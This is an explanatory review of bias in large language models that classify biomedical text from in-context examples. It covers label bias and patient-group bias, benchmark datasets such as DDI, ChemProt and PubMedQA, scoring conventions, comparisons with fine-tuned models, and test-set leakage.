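# Bias in Clinical and Biomedical Text Classification by Large Language Models with In-Context Examples: Evaluation and Mitigation

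## What does it mean for a language model to classify medical text from examples, and what counts as bias?

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories. In medicine, the text may be a sentence from a journal, an abstract or a doctor's note, and the categories depend on who needs the answer. A drug-safety team may need to find sentences that report an interaction between two drugs, while a hospital may need to find radiology reports that call for another scan. For years, researchers built such classifiers by training a model on thousands of labelled cases. With a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text, the user can instead write an instruction, add a few labelled examples and the new text, and read the model's answer.

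A language model that classifies text from examples in its prompt is using in-context learning. It does the task from the prompt alone, with no change to its parameters, the numbers learned in training. In *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues (2022) credit the idea to the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They also explain that it is attractive in biomedicine because expert labels are expensive and a prompt needs very few of them.

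A model that classifies text from examples can favor some categories regardless of the text, and it can make more mistakes on some patients' records than on others'. Researchers call both faults bias, but they are separate.

### From a prompt to a class

This prompt contains one solved case. It follows the template that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues wrote for drug interactions, slightly shortened:

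```
Classify the interaction between the two drugs as
advice, effect, mechanism, other or none.

Sentence: Grepafloxacin may inhibit the metabolism of theobromine.
Drug 1: grepafloxacin
Drug 2: theobromine
Interaction: mechanism

Sentence: Concurrent use of phenothiazines may antagonize
the anorectic effect of diethylpropion.
Drug 1: phenothiazines
Drug 2: diethylpropion
Interaction:
```

The solved case is an in-context example, also called a "demonstration" or "shot". Each category is a class, and the word that stands for it in the prompt is its label. The prompt ends with "Interaction:", and the model has to continue it. The correct continuation is "effect", because the sentence reports that one drug weakens the other's appetite-suppressing action.

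A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At the point where the prompt ends, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Nearly all of those tokens are irrelevant to the task. Lin and You (2024), in *COBias and Debias*, a study of uneven accuracy across classes, therefore keep only the probabilities of the label words and divide each by their sum:

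$$p_j = \frac{P(\text{label}_j \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_k P(\text{label}_k \mid \text{prompt})}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest p. Suppose the model gives "effect" a probability of 0.24, "mechanism" 0.18, "advice" 0.09, "none" 0.06 and "other" 0.03. These add up to 0.60, and the remaining 0.40 goes to words that are not labels. Dividing the five probabilities by 0.60 gives 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the prediction is "effect".

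The division doesn't change which label ranks first, but it yields class probabilities that a researcher can compare across texts and that an inference-time correction can reweight without changing the model's parameters. The procedure always selects a label, even when the model assigns all five a low probability. It also compares words rather than medical concepts. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues labelled one class "other", while Lin and You labelled the same class "Interaction", and a model may consistently assign a higher probability to one of these words for reasons unrelated to pharmacology.

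Researchers cannot always see the probabilities a model assigns to each label. When Lin and You ran their tests, ChatGPT returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, which might leave out a label, so they used the word the model wrote as its prediction. Researchers also have to rely on the written answer when a model reasons at length before answering and the user gets only the text. They then can't tell how close in probability the second most likely label was to the chosen one.

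A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the new text but no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used at most five examples per prompt for this kind of task because GPT-3 could process only a limited length of text.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's parameters. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn et al., 2020) describes the standard method. The researcher adds a small prediction layer to an existing language model, runs labelled cases through both, and uses gradient descent to adjust the parameters of both so that the predictions move towards the right labels. The resulting model is specialised and often small. Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT from scratch on text from PubMed, an index of biomedical articles, then fine-tuned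 it for each task. It has about 100 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

Gu and colleagues had 25,296 labelled training pairs for drug interactions. *Can NLI Provide Proper Indirect Supervision for Low-resource Biomedical Relation Extraction?* (2022) reports that about 85% of the training pairs have no interaction, so a fine-tuned model has ample evidence that "none" is the usual answer. A prompt with one or five examples gives a model almost no information about how common each class is.

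### The texts that researchers test on

Three collections of scientific text recur in this field, and all three belong to BLURB, the benchmark that Gu and colleagues assembled.

| Dataset | One item | Test items | Class counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | two drugs in a sentence | 5,716 | none 4,737; effect 360; mechanism 302; advice 221; int 96 |
| ChemProt | a chemical and a protein in a sentence | 15,745 | none about 12,300; downregulator 1,661; upregulator 665; substrate 644; antagonist 293; agonist 195 |
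| PubMedQA | a question and an abstract | 500 | in all 1,000 labelled items: yes 552; no 338; maybe 110 |

*The DDI corpus* (Herrero-Zazo, Segura-Bedmar and colleagues, 2013) describes a drug–drug interaction (DDI) dataset built from 792 texts in the DrugBank database and 233 Medline abstracts. Most of it is therefore reference prose about drugs, although the BLURB paper describes it as PubMed abstracts. Pharmacists marked four types of interaction. "Mechanism" covers sentences on how one drug changes the body's absorption, breakdown or removal of another. "Effect" covers the consequences of an interaction, such as a rash in volunteers who took two drugs together. "Advice" covers recommendations, such as a warning against taking Uroxatral with other alpha-blockers. "Int" covers sentences that report only that an interaction exists.

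The experts did not always agree. Herrero-Zazo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and reaches 1 when two annotators match perfectly. Kappa was generally above 0.80, but for interactions in the Medline abstracts it was between 0.55 and 0.72. Some of the answers counted as model errors on those abstracts are therefore ones on which two pharmacists might disagree.

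Everything else goes into the null class, "none". Some null sentences explicitly deny an interaction. *Multichannel Convolutional Neural Network for Biological Relation Extraction* gives the example of thiazide diuretics that did not interfere with the absorption of digoxin. Other null sentences just mention two drugs together. One DDI sentence lists six drugs that inhibit the same enzyme, but reports no interaction within any of the fifteen pairs they form. Lists like this are one reason the null class is so large.

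The no-interaction class makes up 83% of the test set according to Lin and You's confusion tables, although they give a figure of around 90% in their text. The tables contain 979 true interactions, while Segura-Bedmar, Martínez and Herrero-Zazo (2013) list 984 in *SemEval-2013 Task 9*, their paper on the contest for which the corpus was made. That difference of five is too small to matter, but the 90% figure would mislead anyone who used it as a baseline.

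ChemProt uses the same task format as DDI, but with chemical–protein pairs instead of drug pairs. Its labels are broader than their names suggest. *Extracting chemical–protein relations using attention-based neural networks* lists inhibitors under "downregulator" and activators under "upregulator". The null class is also looser than DDI's. The annotators sorted relations into ten groups, but BLURB scores only five and puts all other pairs in the null class, including pairs that have a relation from one of the other groups. *Extraction of chemical–protein interactions from the literature using neural networks* (Antunes and Matos, 2019) counts 3,458 test relations in the five scored groups. BLURB has 15,745 test pairs, so roughly 78% are in the null class. This is an estimate because a few of the 3,458 relations span two sentences, and BLURB excludes those.

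Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built *PubMedQA* from articles whose titles are questions. They cut the conclusion from each abstract and had two medical students label the answer yes, no or maybe. One question is whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The answer is yes, as the abstract reports atrial fibrillation in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others. Answering "yes" to every question would score 55.2%, while a single human annotator scored 78.0%. Some recent work uses the name PubMedQA for a harder task. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), for example, reports on a variant without the abstract, in which the system has to search the literature for evidence. Scores on that variant are not comparable with scores on the original.

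Clinical notes are a different kind of text, and they usually come from MIMIC-IV. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the database, which was drawn from the records of a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. PhysioNet, which distributes the notes, lists 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports for 237,427 patients. Three underscores replace each name or other identifying detail. The notes have no standard set of classes, so each study chooses its own question and labels. This makes results on MIMIC much harder to compare than results on DDI.

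### How to score a classifier

The confusion table below compares each item's true class (rows) with the class Llama-2-13B predicted (columns). Llama-2-13B is an open model with 13 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Lin and You gave it one in-context example and a list of the five options, and ran it on the whole DDI test set. The model is several generations old, so its results don't show what current systems can do, but its errors illustrate the measures clearly.

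| True class | none | effect | mechanism | advice | int | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,749 | 438 | 1,498 | 546 | 506 | 4,737 | 36.9% |
| effect | 118 | 33 | 110 | 52 | 47 | 360 | 9.2% |
| mechanism | 77 | 28 | 123 | 45 | 29 | 302 | 40.7% |
| advice | 84 | 15 | 62 | 36 | 24 | 221 | 16.3% |
| int | 34 | 11 | 28 | 13 | 10 | 96 | 10.4% |
| Total predicted | 2,062 | 525 | 1,821 | 692 | 616 | 5,716 | |
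| Precision | 84.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 1.6% | | |

Class recall, which Lin and You call "class accuracy", is the share of items truly in a class that the model assigns to that class. For "mechanism" it is 123 out of 302, or 40.7%. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of items assigned to a class that truly belong to it. The model labeled 1,821 pairs "mechanism", and 123 of those labels were correct, which is 6.8%. Prevalence is the share of all items that truly belong to a class. For "mechanism" it is 302 out of 5,716, or 5.3%.

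Precision, unlike recall, depends on prevalence. If half of all pairs were true "mechanism" pairs and the model treated each kind of pair as it does now, recall would stay at 41%, but precision would rise from 7% to about 56%. A classifier that performs acceptably on an evenly balanced test set can therefore produce mostly false alarms on real text, where the class of interest is rare.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With several classes, micro-F1 pools all the cases before computing the score, so common classes dominate. Macro-F1 computes F1 for each class and averages the results, so a class of 96 "int" pairs counts as much as a class of 360 "effect" pairs.

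Scores also depend on whether the null class is counted. Papers on DDI and ChemProt usually leave it out of micro-F1, as *Can NLI Provide Proper Indirect Supervision for Low-resource Biomedical Relation Extraction?* does. Llama-2-13B labeled 3,654 pairs as some type of interaction and got 202 of them right, out of 979 real interactions, which gives a micro-F1 of 8.7%. The macro-F1 over the same four types is 7.4%. When the null class is included, macro-F1 rises to 16.2% and micro-F1 equals accuracy, 34.1%. The same predictions can therefore score from 7% to 34%, so readers comparing two papers have to check which convention each one used.

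### Two kinds of bias

Label bias is a model's tendency to favour certain labels regardless of the text. In the table, for example, Llama-2-13B answered "mechanism" for 41% of the true mechanism pairs, but also for 32% of the null pairs, 31% of the effect pairs, 29% of the int pairs and 28% of the advice pairs. When it answered "int", the pair was no more likely to be an int pair than one picked at random.

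The favoured label differs from model to model. When Lin and You ran the same test on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, it labelled 2,351 pairs "int", a class with 96 true members. Its recall for "int" was therefore high, at 73%, but its precision was 3%. A model can raise its recall for one class by over-using that label, so high recall for one class is weak evidence of good performance without the results for the other classes.

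Uneven recall suggests label bias but does not prove it, because some classes are harder to classify. A more direct check is to remove the text, as Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did when they replaced the sentence and the drug names with "N/A" and measured GPT-3's label probabilities. Any remaining preference for a label had to come from the model and the rest of the prompt.

Label bias makes drug-safety researchers waste time on irrelevant text and miss real interactions. A researcher who used the Llama-2-13B output as a filter would have to check 3,654 flagged pairs, of which 666 describe a real interaction of some type. The researcher would also miss 313 real interactions that the model labeled "none". These include 84 pairs from the "advice" class, which contains explicit warnings about drug combinations. Such misses can later harm patients. Herrero-Zazo and colleagues cite drug-safety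 studies in which an interaction was discovered only after millions of people had been exposed to it.

Group bias is a difference in errors or outputs between patient groups, such as those defined by sex, age or race. It can occur in de-identification, the removal of names from medical notes, which is a classification task because a program must decide whether each word is part of a name. If the program misses names from one ethnic group more often than names from other groups, it exposes those patients' identities more often. PhysioNet's *Annotated MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for a study on deidentification of names* (2023) supplies names and note templates for research on this problem. Researchers can change the name in a template and keep the rest of the note the same.

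A model can have label bias without treating patient groups differently, and vice versa. For example, a classifier might read radiology reports and mark those that call for a follow-up scan, with equal numbers of women and men in each class. If it correctly labels 95% of the reports that need follow-up but only 60% of those that do not, and these figures are the same for both sexes, it has label bias because it overuses the label "follow-up", but it treats women and men alike. If recall is instead 90% in both classes for men and 70% in both classes for women, the classifier favors neither label, and COBias, the average gap in recall between pairs of classes, is 0. However, among patients who need another scan, it misses women three times as often as men.

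Label bias is harder to detect when the classifier over-uses "follow-up" for men and "no follow-up" for women to the same degree. The two biases cancel in the pooled figures, and recall is equal across classes. Only separate tables for women and men would reveal them.

Measuring group bias requires data about individual patients. The items in DDI, ChemProt and PubMedQA are published text that isn't linked to individual patients of known sex or age, so these datasets can reveal label bias but not group bias. MIMIC notes can be used to measure both because, according to MIT's documentation, identifiers link each note to the rest of the patient's record.

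Group bias in a classifier can also distort research that uses it to gather data. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 true cases among men and 1,000 among women, and the classifier finds 90% of the men's cases and 70% of the women's. After removing false positives by hand, a researcher would count 900 men and 700 women, and might well publish a sex difference caused entirely by the cases the classifier missed.

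## How accurate is in-context learning on biomedical relation extraction and question answering?

Relation extraction is the task of identifying from a text how two named things are related, such as two drugs or a gene and a disease. In-context learning was poor at this at first. In 2022, GPT-3 was less accurate than fine-tuned models hundreds of times smaller trained on the same 100 labelled examples. Newer models do far better and sometimes match fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned models are still more accurate on most relation extraction datasets with large training sets, but the two approaches are about equally accurate on question answering.

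### GPT-3 against small fine-tuned models

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared GPT-3 with three small fine-tuned models, giving each method only 100 labelled cases. They chose GPT-3's prompt from eight versions by testing each on those cases. They fine-tuned PubMedBERT, BioBERT-large (also trained on PubMed text) and RoBERTa-large (trained on general text) on the same cases. They repeated everything with three different sets of 100 and tested on up to 1,000 items per dataset. Limiting the labelled data in this way avoids overstating how well a model learns from a few examples, which can easily happen when researchers use a large labelled set to choose the best prompt but report that the model needed only five examples.

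GPT-3 was used with two aids, retrieval and contextual calibration. For each test sentence, retrieval searched the 100 cases for the most similar sentences and put up to five of them in the prompt. Contextual calibration used the "N/A" check for label bias to correct the model's predictions at inference time. It calculated the rescaling that would make all labels equally likely when the text was missing, then applied that rescaling to the real cases.

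The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task in GAD, the third dataset, is only to decide whether a sentence reports a link between a gene and a disease.

| Dataset | PubMedBERT | BioBERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3 | GPT-3 precision | GPT-3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 10% | 49% |
| ChemProt | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 16% | 69% |
| GAD | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 51% | 92% |

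RoBERTa-large beat GPT-3 on all three datasets. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues write that the fine-tuned models beat GPT-3 on every dataset, but PubMedBERT did not beat it on GAD. That exception means little, because PubMedBERT's GAD score had a standard deviation of seven points across the three training sets. GPT-3's GAD score also came from answering "yes" too often, as it reported about 1.8 times as many links as there were.

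Results were worst on DDI. GPT-3 predicted about five interactions for every real one. Since real interactions make up 17% of the test pairs, GPT-3 must have labelled roughly 87% of all pairs as interactions. The same calculation gives about 52% for RoBERTa-large, still about three times the true share. This is partly because the researchers spread the 100 training cases evenly over the five classes. Only a fifth of the cases were null pairs, so neither method could learn how common null pairs really are.

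On DDI, the fine-tuned models improved steadily as the labelled data grew to 200 and then 500 cases. For GPT-3, the extra cases only gave the retrieval program more sentences to choose from, and GPT-3 fell further behind.

### Why GPT-3 rarely answered "none"

Contextual calibration should help a model that neglects one label. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured its effect by removing each aid in turn on 250 DDI validation cases, using a single training set.

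| Version of GPT-3 | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and calibration | 0.261 | 16.1% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval only | 0.236 | 14.6% | 62.0% |
| Calibration only | 0.186 | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| Neither | 0.169 | 10.9% | 38.0% |

Retrieval added about seven points of F1 and calibration about two. The researchers take this as confirmation that calibration works, but the gain is small in absolute terms. The percentages fit a sample with 50 real interactions. If so, adding calibration to retrieval raised the number of correctly labeled interactions from 31 to 34, while GPT-3 still reported about 210 of the 250 pairs as interactions. Calibration didn't fix the shortage of "none" answers, and it couldn't have fixed much of it, because it aims to make all labels equally likely when there is no text, and "none" should be far more likely than the other four combined.

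The researchers then examined predictions on individual sentences using LIME, a technique that masks a few words at a time and measures how the prediction changes. On true interactions, GPT-3 and RoBERTa-large relied on the same informative phrases, such as "anorectic effect". They differed on null pairs. One sentence lists several antidepressants of the same type and states that taking them with L-tryptophan may increase side effects. When asked about two of the listed antidepressants, GPT-3 wrongly answered "effect", mainly because of single words such as "increase". RoBERTa-large correctly answered "none", relying on "with L-tryptophan", the phrase that makes clear which drugs interact. These few chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the null class is hard because the absence of an interaction often has to be inferred from the structure of the sentence,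 while an interaction is usually stated in explicit words.

GPT-3 made the opposite mistake in the related task of finding disease names in sentences. It too often gave an empty answer, as if the sentence contained no disease names, and so found only 35% of them. When the researchers removed all sentences without diseases from the dataset, GPT-3 found 59% of the names, while RoBERTa-large improved only from 69% to 73%.

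They also added one more disease-free example to a two-example prompt. The average probability of an empty answer rose from 19% to 49% for sentences without a disease, but also from 16% to 41% for sentences with one. The extra example made GPT-3 more likely to give an empty answer without making it much better at telling when that answer was correct.

### What newer models score

*Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared large language models with a stronger baseline, the best published fine-tuned systems, which had been trained on full training sets rather than 100 cases. The table gives macro-F1 for ChemProt and DDI, and accuracy for PubMedQA, with zero, one and five examples in the prompt.

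| Model | ChemProt (0 / 1 / 5) | DDI (0 / 1 / 5) | PubMedQA (0 / 1 / 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.21 / 0.17 | 66% / 46% / 69% |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 / 0.34 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 63% / 71% / 76% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.14 / 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.18 / 0.17 | 55% / 27% / 60% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.62 | 80% |
| Best earlier fine-tuned system | 0.73 | 0.79 | 73% |

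On relation extraction, GPT-4 scored about half as high as the older specialised systems. The Llama-2-13B results are more informative because they compare the same model with and without fine-tuning. Its score on DDI rose from 0.17 with five in-context examples to 0.62 after fine-tuning, so the model was capable of the task, but five examples weren't enough for it to perform well.

In *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran the same test with the same prompt templates on two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. With five examples, GPT-5 scored 0.62 on ChemProt, which narrowed the gap to the specialised system from 36 points to 12. On DDI, GPT-4o scored 0.787, just below the specialised system's 0.792.

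That would mean that in-context learning has caught up on DDI, the dataset where GPT-3 did worst. The size of the jump is puzzling because GPT-4 scored only 0.33 with the same kind of prompt. Hou and colleagues suggest only that the set of labels and the way a model follows the prompt matter a great deal. GPT-5's exact score is also uncertain. A follow-up, *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), reports 0.786 on DDI, but the average over ten datasets in the 2025 article implies a score nearer 0.69. Even the lower score is about twice GPT-4's. The follow-up still recommends fine-tuned models for large-scale extraction, with GPT-5 as a second opinion on ambiguous cases.

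### One pair at a time, or a whole abstract at once

*Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) gives results for each type of relation, which show differences between classes that an overall score doesn't. It tested four recent open models on BioREDirect, a dataset of PubMed abstracts in which experts marked relations between genes, diseases, chemicals and genetic variants. The test set has 400 abstracts and 6,036 relations, many of which span more than one sentence. Two of the models are from Google's Gemma-4 family and two are from Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 family, and each has roughly 25 to 35 billion parameters. Every prompt described the relation types in words taken from the annotators' guidelines and gave a few solved examples that covered all the types.

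Two ways of setting up relation extraction were compared. In pairwise classification, the model gets an abstract with two names marked and answers with one relation type or "None". An abstract with five names contains ten pairs, so it takes ten calls to the model. In joint generation, the model gets the abstract with all the names marked and lists every relation it finds in one answer.

The best micro-F1 among the LLMs was 0.44, from Qwen3.5-27B with pairwise classification. An earlier attempt with DeepSeek-V3 and a few examples had reached 0.34, and a PubMedBERT system fine-tuned on the dataset reached 0.56. On macro-F1, which counts every relation type equally, Gemma-4 with joint generation scored higher than PubMedBERT, 0.45 to 0.38. The scores by relation type, here for Gemma-4-31B, show why.

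| Relation type | Test cases | Gemma-4, pairwise | Gemma-4, joint | PubMedBERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 2,759 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Positive correlation | 1,751 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Negative correlation | 1,192 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cotreatment | 172 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Bind | 136 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Comparison | 13 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Conversion | 13 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

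Gemma-4's lead in macro-F1 depends on "conversion", where one chemical turns into another. PubMedBERT got none of the 13 cases of this type right. Without it, the average over the other six types is 0.54 for PubMedBERT and 0.49 for Gemma-4. Mraz and colleagues also list "cotreatment" among the rare types on which the prompted model does better, but in their results it does slightly worse. Gemma-4's advantage is better supported on "bind", direct contact between molecules, where it leads by 12 points on 136 cases. It is still plausible that prompted models do better on rare types, because a fine-tuned model has few training examples to learn from, while a prompted model can work from a description of the type.

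The "association" label explains most of the micro-F1 gap between Gemma-4 and PubMedBERT. It makes up 46% of the relations, and annotators used it when they couldn't settle on anything more specific. Gemma-4 tended to choose a more specific type. Sometimes it read too much into the text, but sometimes the text supported its choice. For example, one abstract says that a certain RNA molecule was found to bind to another, but the dataset labels the pair "association". PubMedBERT had seen many such labels in training and could learn when annotators use the vague one. PubMedBERT also does better on positive and negative correlations, the next two most common types.

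The models' errors depended on the task format. With pairwise classification, the models found more of the true relations but also reported more false ones. If a text said that A activates B and B activates C, they often reported a direct relation between A and C. A pairwise prompt names two entities and asks how they are related, which may make the models less likely to answer "None". With joint generation, they reported the most prominent relations but missed others, especially in crowded abstracts.

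Cost differs far more than accuracy does. In runs with reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, pairwise classification cost about ten times as much as joint generation for Gemma-4-31B and about twenty times as much for Qwen3.5-27B. Reasoning raised the pairwise micro-F1 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 0.11 to 0.43, but it barely changed the score of Gemma-4-31B (0.43 without and 0.42 with) and raised that model's cost more than eightyfold. Differences of a point or two between these models shouldn't count for much, because Mraz and colleagues saw small changes from run to run even with fixed settings and report no confidence intervals.

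### When the model must also find the names

In all the relation extraction tests so far, the names were already marked in the text. In practice, a program usually has to find them first, and every mistake at that stage makes it miss a relation. *A Benchmark for End-to-End Zero-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with LLMs* (Brokman, Ai and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4-turbo and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on finding both the names and the relations in seven datasets, with no examples.

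Both models did well on datasets with only one or two relation types. GPT-4-turbo reached an F1 of 0.69 on adverse drug effects. They did poorly on datasets with four to eight types: o1 scored 0.36 on DDI, 0.27 on ChemProt and 0.23 on BioRED, which has the same eight relation types as BioREDirect. The researchers warn that the link between performance and the number of relation types may be a coincidence. Fine-tuned systems had reached 0.41 on DDI and 0.69 on ChemProt, but each paper computes F1 differently, and only the ChemProt gap is large enough to be clear.

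When the models had the right names, they seldom chose the wrong relation. More often they got the boundaries of a name wrong, such as giving "methamphetamine-induced psychosis" where the dataset has "psychosis". They also listed too few relations when a text contained many. On DDI, o1 had a precision of 46% and a recall of 29%, so it reported too few interactions, whereas GPT-3 had reported them nearly everywhere. Prompted models therefore have no fixed tendency to over-report or under-report, and results on one format are little evidence of how they will do on another.

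Models may also omit a condition that a relation depends on. Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CondRelBench*, cite a study in which having two or more births was associated with a lower risk of breast cancer only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. A program that records only "births lower breast cancer risk" identifies the relation correctly but misstates the finding. They collected 1,397 conditional statements from PubMed articles and asked models to extract each relation and its condition.

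All the scores on PubMed text were low. Llama-3.3-70B reached an F1 of 0.14 with one example, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.12 with two. FLAN-T5-Base, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.23 after fine-tuning on PubMed statements of this kind. Fine-tuned SpanBERT, also a small model, reached only 0.01. Kimi-K2, a prompted model, scored 0.87 on artificial paragraphs written from templates but 0.13 on the PubMed text, so results on artificial text are a poor guide to performance on real articles.

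Anuyah and colleagues also asked models to judge claims whose conditions had been removed or altered. The right answer was often "not enough evidence", the counterpart of "none" in DDI, but prompted models often labeled the broader claim as supported. Small models trained on biomedical text and then fine-tuned were the best at accounting for the condition.

### Question answering

Prompted models do much better on PubMedQA's yes, no or maybe questions. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 with five examples answered 76% correctly, compared with 73% for the best earlier fine-tuned system. A newer model, Llama-2-13B, reached 80% with fine-tuning. Answering a question about an abstract is closer to ordinary reading than the DDI task is, and the labels "yes" and "no" need no special definition.

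Progress on this dataset has been slow since then. The averages that Hou and colleagues report imply about 77% for GPT-5 with five examples, only a point or so above GPT-4. GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 in medicine generally. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the score rose from 77% to 96%. Since a weak model, a strong model and a human annotator (at 78%) all score within a few points of each other on this dataset, the remaining disagreements are probably about the labels.

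Hou and colleagues' 2026 audit supports that reading. Medical experts reviewed questions from nine datasets that the models had got wrong according to the official answers, and found outdated terms, overlapping categories and annotation errors. In PubMedQA, they found studies whose results held only for some patients or under some conditions, but whose labels had to be yes, no or maybe. The experts reviewed only answers marked wrong, though. Some answers marked right must also match incorrect labels, so the audit doesn't show how much higher or lower the true scores would be.

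Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model handles questions whose correct answer is "maybe". These are 11% of the questions, so a model that never answers "maybe" can still score 89%, higher than any of these results. A confident "yes" to an unsettled question may be the worst mistake for a reader who wants to know whether a treatment works, but accuracy counts it the same as any other mistake.

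### What the examples add

Adding examples to the prompt does not always improve accuracy. On PubMedQA, going from no examples to one lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 66% to 46% and Llama-2-13B's from 55% to 27%. Always answering "yes" would have scored higher than either model did with one example. The drops are consistent with the models favouring the label of the single example, though overall accuracy can't confirm this. With five examples, both models scored higher than with none. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 63% with no examples to 71% with one and 76% with five.

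Examples mainly help weaker models format their answers. Without examples, Llama-2-13B gave 2,376 answers in the wrong format on ChemProt, 14% of the total, and another 506 that didn't address the question. A single example eliminated most of these errors, but the model's F1 fell from 0.14 to 0.07.

Choosing examples similar to each case helped GPT-3 more than any other technique tried. Chen and colleagues found that it helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 little with relation extraction, but did help them with question answering and classifying documents by topic.

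Five examples raise the average scores of GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4 over ten datasets by about two points, once an apparent copying error is corrected. Hou and colleagues report that GPT-5's average rose from 0.477 without examples to 0.502 with five, and GPT-4o's from 0.445 to 0.461. They report a larger rise for GPT-4, from 0.413 to 0.455, but they seem to have miscopied its score on one text simplification dataset. They use 0.486, which is GPT-4's overall average in the original table by Chen and colleagues; the table gives 0.241 for that dataset. With the original score, GPT-4's average rises only to 0.431.

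Defining each label clearly may improve accuracy as much as giving examples does. Creangă, Marchitan and Dinu (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*, asked models whether a sentence reports a link between a genetic variant and a trait, reports that there is none, or leaves the question open. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored a macro-F1 of 0.81 with a zero-shot prompt that explained when to choose each answer. Adding one example per class raised its score to 0.86. OpenAI's o1 reached 0.89 with one example per class, matching the best fine-tuned model on this dataset.

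In the same study, fine-tuning worked much better than in-context learning for rating reported links as weak, moderate or strong. With one example in the prompt, o1 scored 0.38 and Gemini 2.0 Pro 0.34, while a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 0.60. The boundary between "moderate" and "strong" is a convention among the annotators, and a model probably needs to see many of their decisions to learn it. The "association" class in BioREDirect poses the same problem.

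Fine-tuning results also vary between research groups. The small models that Creangă and colleagues fine-tuned scored between 0.52 and 0.63 on the first task, while other researchers had already reached 0.87 and 0.88 on the same dataset with small biomedical models. The model o1 was one or two points ahead of those stronger models, but it would have looked far better if compared only with the weaker ones. The dataset is also small, with only 483 sentences that mention both a variant and a trait.

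### Leaked test sets and unreliable labels

The test questions and answers for DDI, ChemProt and PubMedQA have been on the web for years, so a large model may have been trained on them. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Brokman and colleagues raise this problem but are somewhat reassured by the low scores on ChemProt and BioRED, since a model that had memorised the answers would have scored higher. That reasoning applies only to those two datasets and those two models. It doesn't rule out leakage where it would matter, behind a high score such as GPT-4o's on DDI.

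A model is less likely to have seen the test labels in training if they were published after its release. CondRelBench meets this condition for GPT-5.4-mini, and the model did badly on it. But the task is also harder, so we can't tell from this result how much leaked labels have inflated older scores. Leakage would mostly favour the prompted models, because PubMedBERT and its relatives learned from PubMed articles rather than from web pages that might contain the test labels.

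Scoring can distort the comparison in the other direction. When a model writes out relations in its own words, exact matching rejects "dexamethasone" if the dataset has the abbreviation "dex". In *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction*, Laskar, Jahan and colleagues (2025) tried using eight language models as judges instead. The models counted the relations in each answer and how many were correct, but they usually agreed with human judges on both counts less than half the time. Asking for answers in a fixed structure improved the language models' accuracy by about 15% on average. Pairwise classification avoids these problems because the model picks a label from a list.

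Wrong or missing labels hurt both fine-tuned and prompted models, but not equally. When Brokman and colleagues checked the relations that their models had supposedly invented, many turned out to be real ones that the annotators had missed. A fine-tuned model learns from the same annotators who wrote the test labels, so it can pick up their habits, including skipping certain relations or falling back on a vague label. A prompted model has only the instructions and a few examples, so it loses points whenever the annotators departed from their own guidelines. The fine-tuned model's learned habits are useful for extending an existing database, where new entries need to follow the old conventions. But someone who wants to know what an abstract says about two molecules may be better off with the prompted model.

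## Why do the prompt and its examples push a model toward certain labels?

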